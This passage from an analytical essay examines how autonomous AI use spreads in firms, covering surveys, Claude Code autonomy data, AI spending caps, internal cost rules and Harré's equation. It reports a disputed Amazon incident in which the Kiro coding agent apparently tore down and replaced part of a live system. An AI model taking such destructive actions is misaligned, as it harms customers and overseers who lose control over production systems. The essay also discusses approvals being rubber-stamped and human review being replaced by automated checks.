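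Separating the two processes requires data on each team's resources and AI use at two dates. Companies already have the resource figures in their personnel and accounting systems, and those that set AI spending limits by team also have some of the figures on use. Surveys are starting to collect some of this information. The UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) covers the business areas that use AI, the percentage of staff who use it, and spending on it. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines activity records from an AI coding tool with productivity measures from the software platform GitHub. Adding each team's size and budget at the start and end of the year to data like these would make it possible to test which process is spreading AI use.

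A team's total budget, including software, is a better measure of its resources than headcount alone. A team that replaces two of its ten people with software loses a fifth of its staff, but its total budget may grow. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI in more functions, and investing more in changing their operations around it, were more likely to report job losses due to AI. If those losses fall on the teams that use AI most, headcounts would make it look as if selection were working against AI inside firms that are increasing their spending on it.

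### How long AI works without a person

Most of the AI use in these surveys assists people rather than running autonomously. The surveys count as users both an employee who reads a chatbot's draft email before sending it and a company whose software answers customers all night unsupervised. In the Census study, 66% of firms using AI used it only to help people with tasks, not to take over tasks or create new ones. Bonney and colleagues report that 71% of the firms that had replaced some tasks had replaced only a small number. The claim about eliminating oversight is mainly about unsupervised use, so the rise to 25% of firms could greatly overstate how far that practice has spread.

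*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes 30 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running programs or sending messages. Six of them, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini Enterprise, let companies build agents that start work when an email arrives or a database changes, with no human involvement while the task runs. The index does not record how often companies use them this way.

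Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has some of the best data on actual use, covering Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software, and the actions that customers' own agents take through its models. Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds between a person's instruction and its next stop. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch of work in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

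The length of a stretch is an imperfect measure of autonomy, since a faster model finishes the same job sooner. But the length increased smoothly and did not jump when new models came out. Anthropic thinks this suggests that models could already work more independently than people let them. If so, much of the growth in autonomy depends on people changing how they use the tool.

New users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for about 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Many seem to have stopped approving each action in advance and started stepping in when something looked wrong, which is still a form of human oversight.

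This looks like conversion, with the same people changing their habits, but it could also be the result of some people leaving. The comparison is between accounts at different stages, and people who dislike giving an agent so much freedom may stop using it long before their 750th session, which would raise the average even if nobody changed. Following the same users from their first session would separate the two explanations, just as following the same firms would for the Census figures.

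Outside Claude Code, 73% of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's models appeared to have a person involved in some way. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. The data come from one company, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering. An AI model classified the actions and could not detect whether someone reviewed the work later. The figures suggest that in early 2026 some human involvement was still normal even among businesses already using agents, though they don't measure what share of companies' work runs without approval.

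Since then, a product change has removed many of the approvals. In August 2026, Anthropic began switching new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans to a mode in which an automated check, instead of the user, reviews each action (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). It announced the same default for most of its Claude apps in October. Users can choose another setting, and administrators can choose one for their whole company. Garner Health, a customer, turned on the new mode for all 550 of its employees.

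This is large-scale conversion, since no budget or market share has to change. Because the same default reaches many competing firms at once, it can also reduce the differences between them that selection acts on.

The new default may change practice less than it changes the settings. Before the switch, users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, but Anthropic suspects that many people were clicking through without reading. For those users, the new default removed a step that had already stopped working as a check.

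## Internal budgets, failure costs and human review of AI agents

The way a firm charges its teams for staff, software and mistakes partly determines whether a team gains by dropping human review. If the team pays for its own reviewers while the whole firm pays for its errors, letting AI agents work unchecked saves money that the team can use to grow. Different charging rules could remove this advantage without any change in the technology.

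### When software is easier to get than staff

In 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told employees that teams must show why AI cannot do a job before asking for more people or resources (Fortune, 2025). According to TechRadar's *Don't ask for more staff if AI can already do the job*, Lütke also planned to add questions about AI to performance reviews and encouraged employees to consider how autonomous agents could join their teams.

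The requirement is one-sided, since a team that wants an agent doesn't have to show that a person couldn't do the work. One objection in Forrester's *What You Can Learn From Shopify’s CEO’s Memo On Workforce AI* is that nobody can prove a negative. A team that wants human reviewers would find the requirement especially hard to meet, because an AI system can nearly always produce some kind of review. The team would have to show that this review is not good enough, probably before anything has gone wrong.

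Most of the effect of Shopify's rule is probably conversion. The rule covers every team, and a team that gives up on hiring and uses AI instead changes its practice without taking anything from another team. Selection within the firm begins when budgets diverge, for instance if a team that relies on agents keeps taking on work while a team that needs a reviewer cannot get one.

The same distinction between conversion and selection applies when firms cut jobs to pay for AI. *Workforce cuts risk undermining AI investments* (Woollacott, 2026) reports figures from the research firm Gartner showing that 54% of businesses with annual revenue of at least $250 million plan to fund AI through cost-cutting and fewer jobs in sales and administration. A firm that dismisses ten clerks and buys AI for the same department has converted that department, but it would be selection if the firm spent the savings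 on another department that already runs agents.

Gartner's figures on where the money has come from so far are less dramatic. A quarter of firms used savings on staff or consultants, and 23% took money from budgets outside IT, such as marketing or operations. But 46% used new money, which lets units that use AI grow without shrinking the others. (The percentages for all sources add up to more than 100, so some firms must have used several.)

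Some cuts are much larger than a reallocation between departments. Block, a payments company, laid off 40% of its staff in 2026 while greatly expanding its use of AI, according to *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending* (Rogelberg, 2026). A cut of that size could involve both routes, and measuring how much each route contributed would require figures for each team.

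### Limits on AI spending

By late 2026 many companies were also restricting AI use, mainly because of the cost. AI providers usually charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. Earlier in the year, companies such as Meta and Salesforce had encouraged employees to use as many tokens as possible. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, later talked to more than 50 corporate customers and found that AI budgets had become normal, ranging from $250 to tens of thousands of dollars a month. Kay reports in *Tesla Caps Employee AI Spend at $200 per Week After Adoption Push* that some Tesla engineers were using thousands of dollars' worth of tokens a week before the company introduced its limit in July.

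Miguel Milano, chief operating officer of the business software company Salesforce, set monthly limits on AI token spending by job role, according to Business of GTM's *Salesforce Memo Sets AI Token Budgets of $100 to $1,000* (2026). Technical sales staff get $1,000, technical staff in customer success and services get $500, and non-technical sales staff get $100. A salesperson with a $1,000 limit can spend up to $1,200 with a second-line manager's approval and up to $3,000 by showing that the return justifies it. Spending more than $3,000 requires approval from finance and the head of the organisation.

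A Salesforce spokesperson said that there were no companywide individual budgets and that team leaders decide. This is compatible with the memo, which covers only three of the company's organisations. But Milano applied the limits to every role in those three, so team leaders there seem to have less freedom than the spokesperson suggested.

Since 1 October 2026, the consulting firm Accenture has centrally funded only $29 a month per person for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, according to an internal announcement reported by Cox (2026) in *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude*. Employees must charge the rest to a project or team through a budget code called a Work Breakdown Structure (Stan, 2026, *Accenture caps staff Claude spending at $29 a month*). An employee who uses $500 a month must now charge $471 of it to a project or team.

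Some employees have tried to upgrade to a premium plan, which includes $250 of use a week, so that their projects would not have to pay. An Accenture spokesperson told Cox that the company makes AI available to all its people and aims "to provide the right tool for the right work". The spokesperson did not dispute the new funding arrangement in that reply.

Both companies' rules begin as orders. Salesforce's limits apply to everyone in a role at once, and people who respond by using less AI have converted. The exceptions allow selection, because a team that can show a good return gets more AI than one that cannot. Accenture's rule leaves even more room for selection, because projects with money to spare can keep using Claude heavily while others cut back. Accenture also told employees that it may move licences to where they provide the most value.

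None of these limits applies specifically to autonomous work. They probably restrain it somewhat, because an agent that works for hours uses more tokens than a chatbot that answers one question. But they also make it more expensive to have a second AI system check the first. Milano wrote that a pilot team at Salesforce spent well under its budget with no drop in output, but those results don't show whether the team made more mistakes.

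### Who pays for a check

Tokens are easy to limit because the provider bills for them. *The AI Bill You're Not Watching* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) points out that agents also use other company resources. A company can easily overlook one of these, its reviewers' time.

Suppose an agent doubles a team's output from 100 code changes a week to 200, and engineers from another team spend 15 minutes reviewing each one. The first team gets credit for twice as much work. The second team spends 50 hours a week on reviews instead of 25, and may look less productive as a result. If the first team had to provide the reviewers itself, those hours would come out of its own time, but it could also get them back by dropping the review.

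Firms can measure speed much sooner than they can measure harm. Heather Zorn, a vice president at Amazon, told a conference that the company measures its employees' use of AI by adoption, then engagement, then efficiency, such as time saved. Rogelberg reports that Zorn called revenue growth the ultimate measure. Serious mistakes should eventually reduce revenue, but a lost customer is hard to trace to one team's unreviewed change.

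### Two disputed failures at Amazon

Amazon has had two well-documented incidents involving AI tools, though it disputes much of the reporting on both. The first was in December 2025, when Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers in one region lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking their cloud spending. According to Last Week in AWS, Amazon's AI coding assistant, Kiro, had torn down and replaced part of a live system. The Stack quotes a senior employee who told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention.

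In a February 2026 statement, Amazon blamed user error. An engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and Amazon argued that this could have caused the same problem with any tool. The two accounts are compatible, since the agent may have taken the destructive step and the permissions may have allowed it. Both matter for deciding who should pay, because the fault could lie with the team that ran the agent, the people who set its permissions, or the developers of Kiro.

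Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. AWS had also been encouraging developers to use the tools. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reports that some employees told the Financial Times the company wanted 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked their progress closely.

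The second incident was part of a series of failures at Amazon's online shop in March 2026, one of which kept customers from completing purchases for nearly six hours. The Financial Times reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* that senior vice president Dave Treadwell had told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes.

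Amazon told Fortune (2026) that these engineers don't need such approval, and in its own statement it called reports of new approval requirements for users of AI tools false. The sign-off rule is therefore disputed and shouldn't count as an established response to AI failures.

The evidence is better for a broader, temporary rule. NDTV, citing Business Insider's reporting on internal documents, reports that Treadwell introduced "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 of the systems most important to customers, as part of a 90-day safety reset. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, attributes the phrase to documents that CNBC obtained. Roytburg also reports that an early draft of a meeting document listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in the incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting.

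Amazon says that only one of the March incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, so the tool was not acting autonomously. A second reviewer would have helped only by noticing that the advice was wrong.

Both the peer review and the "controlled friction" work by conversion, but a rule that covers only some systems also creates differences between teams. If managers compare teams by how much code they release, the teams working on the 335 critical systems will look slow, and money could move toward teams that face fewer checks.

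More review also requires more people with time to do it. Amazon had laid off about 14,000 corporate employees in October 2025 and 16,000 more in January. Roytburg does not report how many of them reviewed code, so the cuts are weak evidence about the cause of the outages. But they suggest that a company may cut staff to pay for faster work and later find it needs some of those people to check the work.

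### Changing who bears the cost

In the earlier model, autonomous operation spreads when a unit's own advantage, b, exceeds the harm to its firm, h, multiplied by the between-firm share of variance, F. Internal rules can change all three. The table starts from the earlier values of b = 0.3, h = 0.5 and F = 0.36. Each cost that is moved or added is 0.2, and autonomy spreads if the last column is positive.

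| Rule | b | h | F | b − h·F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.36 | +0.120 |
| Units pay for part of the harm they cause | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.36 | −0.008 |
| A central office pays for reviewers | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.36 | −0.008 |
| New liability, with the cost spread over the firm | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.36 | +0.048 |
| New liability, with the cost passed on to the unit responsible | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.36 | −0.080 |
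| Each firm has one setting, and firms differ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.200 |

Charging a unit for the harm it causes lowers b and h by the same amount. Total harm and each firm's growth stay the same, but the unit no longer shares that part of the cost with its neighbours. The table leaves out the response head office presumably hopes for, which is that units bring back some of their checks. That would be conversion, and it could matter more than any shift in budgets.

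But such charges give a unit a reason to hide its failures or blame someone else. Amazon reviews incidents to learn from them, and engineers might be less open in those reviews if admitting a failure cost their team money. Rare disasters are another problem. The North warehouse could never pay for the $200 million loss in the earlier example, and its manager would probably have left before it happened. Head office could instead charge North the expected loss every year, but it would need a reliable estimate of a risk that has not yet caused any harm.

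Paying for reviewers centrally has the same effect in the model if 0.2 of the autonomous unit's advantage comes from not paying for them. When reviewers' wages come out of overheads, every unit contributes, whether or not it uses them. A unit then saves no money by dropping review, though it may still gain speed.

A risk office with its own budget would work this way, but it would have to defend that budget in years when nothing went wrong. Because review would seem free, units might also send it everything and then wait weeks for an answer. The office would need authority as well as money, because managers can be slow to act on warnings, as they were at Barings.

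Liability comes from outside the firm. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) mentions, as a possible policy, making companies strictly or proportionally liable for harm from the AI systems they deploy. In the table, a liability of 0.2 is more than enough to stop autonomy from spreading if head office charges it to the unit responsible. It is not enough if the firm absorbs the cost, because autonomous and reviewed units then both pay.

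Liability does nothing about harm that stays inside the firm. It also deters a firm less when the possible damage exceeds its assets. Under strict liability, a firm that had checked carefully would still have to pay, though it should have to less often.

A company-wide setting leaves no differences inside the firm for selection to act on. A bad setting then affects every unit at once, and the firm has no differently run unit to compare them with. Harré makes a similar point about central rules in general, which let a firm act quickly and consistently but try out few arrangements. Local rules allow many experiments at the same time, but they spread slowly and can conflict. A setting also does not guarantee the intended practice, as when Claude Code users approved nearly every request.

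### Harré's equation for people and AI agents

Harré, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, extends the Price equation to organisations that contain both people and AI agents. The trait is performance, π, and "fitness" is whatever helps a member gain influence or resources. With W as average fitness, the equation is

W·Δπ = Cov(group fitness, group performance)
+ E(Cov(human fitness, human performance))
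+ E(Cov(AI fitness, AI performance))
+ E(Cov(human fitness, AI performance))
+ E(Cov(AI fitness, human performance))

The first term is selection between groups, and the next two are selection among people and among AI agents in the same group. The last two, which Harré calls interaction terms, are meant to capture, for example, whether successful people get to work with better AI systems.

The equation has no term for conversion, so it is exact only if no member's performance changes. This omission is serious for AI because an update that improves an existing agent is conversion, and Harré emphasises that companies can update AI systems much faster than people can learn.

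The interaction terms also do not follow from the Price equation; Harré defines them. To calculate one, we take each pair of a person and an agent in a group, multiply how far the person's fitness is above or below the human average by how far the agent's performance is above or below the AI average, and average the results, giving more weight to pairs that work together more. If everyone works equally with every agent, the result is always zero, because the differences from each average cancel out.

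An invented example shows what goes wrong when people and agents don't work together equally. A single group contains two people and two agents of equal size, and nobody's performance changes.

| Member | Fitness | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1.0 | 4 |
| Person 2 | 1.2 | 6 |
| Agent 1 | 1.5 | 7 |
| Agent 2 | 1.7 | 9 |

Average performance rises from 6.5 to about 6.85, and W·Δπ is 0.475. In Harré's equation, the human and AI selection terms are 0.1 each. If everyone works together equally, the interaction terms are zero and the total is 0.2. If Person 1 works only with Agent 1 and Person 2 only with Agent 2, the total is 0.4. If they swap agents, the total is zero. Fitness and performance are the same in all three cases, so the actual value of W·Δπ remains 0.475.

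The Price equation does produce an extra term when people and agents belong to the same group, but it is a different one. If p is the share of the group's resources that people have at the start, selection within the group is

p × (covariance among people) + (1 − p) × (covariance among agents) + p(1 − p) × (difference in average fitness) × (difference in average performance)

In the example this gives 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.475. The last term, 0.375, comes from agents as a whole gaining resources relative to people as a whole. Harré's equation has no term for this shift, which is the main change one would expect when a company replaces staff with software.

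Harré's interaction terms could still be useful for describing who works with which AI system. To find out whether a good agent helps a person get ahead, a researcher could use a regression like the one in contextual analysis, with the person's performance and the agent's performance as separate variables. Harré suggests measuring human fitness by promotions or pay rises and AI fitness by how often a company deploys a system or how much computing power it gets, but these measures have no common unit, so they can't be averaged. Spending on each person and each agent would be a better measure.

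### Ostrom's principles inside a firm

Harré takes ideas for rules from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries without using them up. Ostrom identified eight features of arrangements that last. Harré calls them "alignment operators" because they change what people or AI agents gain from cooperating, and suggests a version of each for AI.

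| Ostrom's principle | Harré's version for AI |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | State what AI may decide and what people must decide |
| Fit with local conditions | Adapt AI systems to local knowledge and ways of working |
| Collective choice | Let those affected take part in decisions about AI |
| Monitoring | Make the behaviour and effects of AI visible |
| Graduated sanctions | Respond in steps, from mild correction to shutting a system down |
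| Conflict resolution | Provide quick ways to dispute and override AI decisions |
| Right to self-govern | Outside authorities respect local rules |
| Nested levels | Coordinate rules from a single workplace up to the whole industry |

In Harré's example of lobster fishing in Maine, groups of fishers defend informal territories. They first warn an intruder, then interfere with the intruder's traps, then destroy gear, and finally exclude the person from the area. A firm's units also share resources they can use up, such as its money and reputation. But lobster fishers know their neighbours and can see their traps, whereas two divisions of a large company may know little about each other's work. Head office would probably have to do much of the monitoring, and Harré counts monitoring among the costs that can make a set of rules not worth having.

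Harré illustrates graduated sanctions with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each spends one year in jail, and if both defect, each spends two. If only one defects, that player goes free and the other gets three years. Defecting always saves a player one year. Harré adds a penalty of λk years for each defection, where k is the player's current count of defections and λ sets the severity. Once λk exceeds one, cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

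If λ is 0.4 and the count starts at zero, a player can gain from the first three defections and starts to lose only with the fourth. This leniency makes sense for small, frequent mistakes, such as a warehouse sometimes sending out a bad order. It would not protect a firm from a practice whose first failure is a catastrophe. To prevent such a failure, the firm would need to set a clear limit in advance, such as requiring a person to approve any order above a certain size.

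Harré's case studies illustrate these ideas but don't test them, because they don't compare similar organisations that did and did not follow Ostrom's principles. One describes a scheduling algorithm at Amazon that gave workers shifts less than eight hours apart, which led to absences, safety incidents and protests. Harré calls its eventual abandonment "negative selection" against rules that violate the principles. But if Amazon stopped using the algorithm, and the sites that had used it did not shrink, this was conversion.
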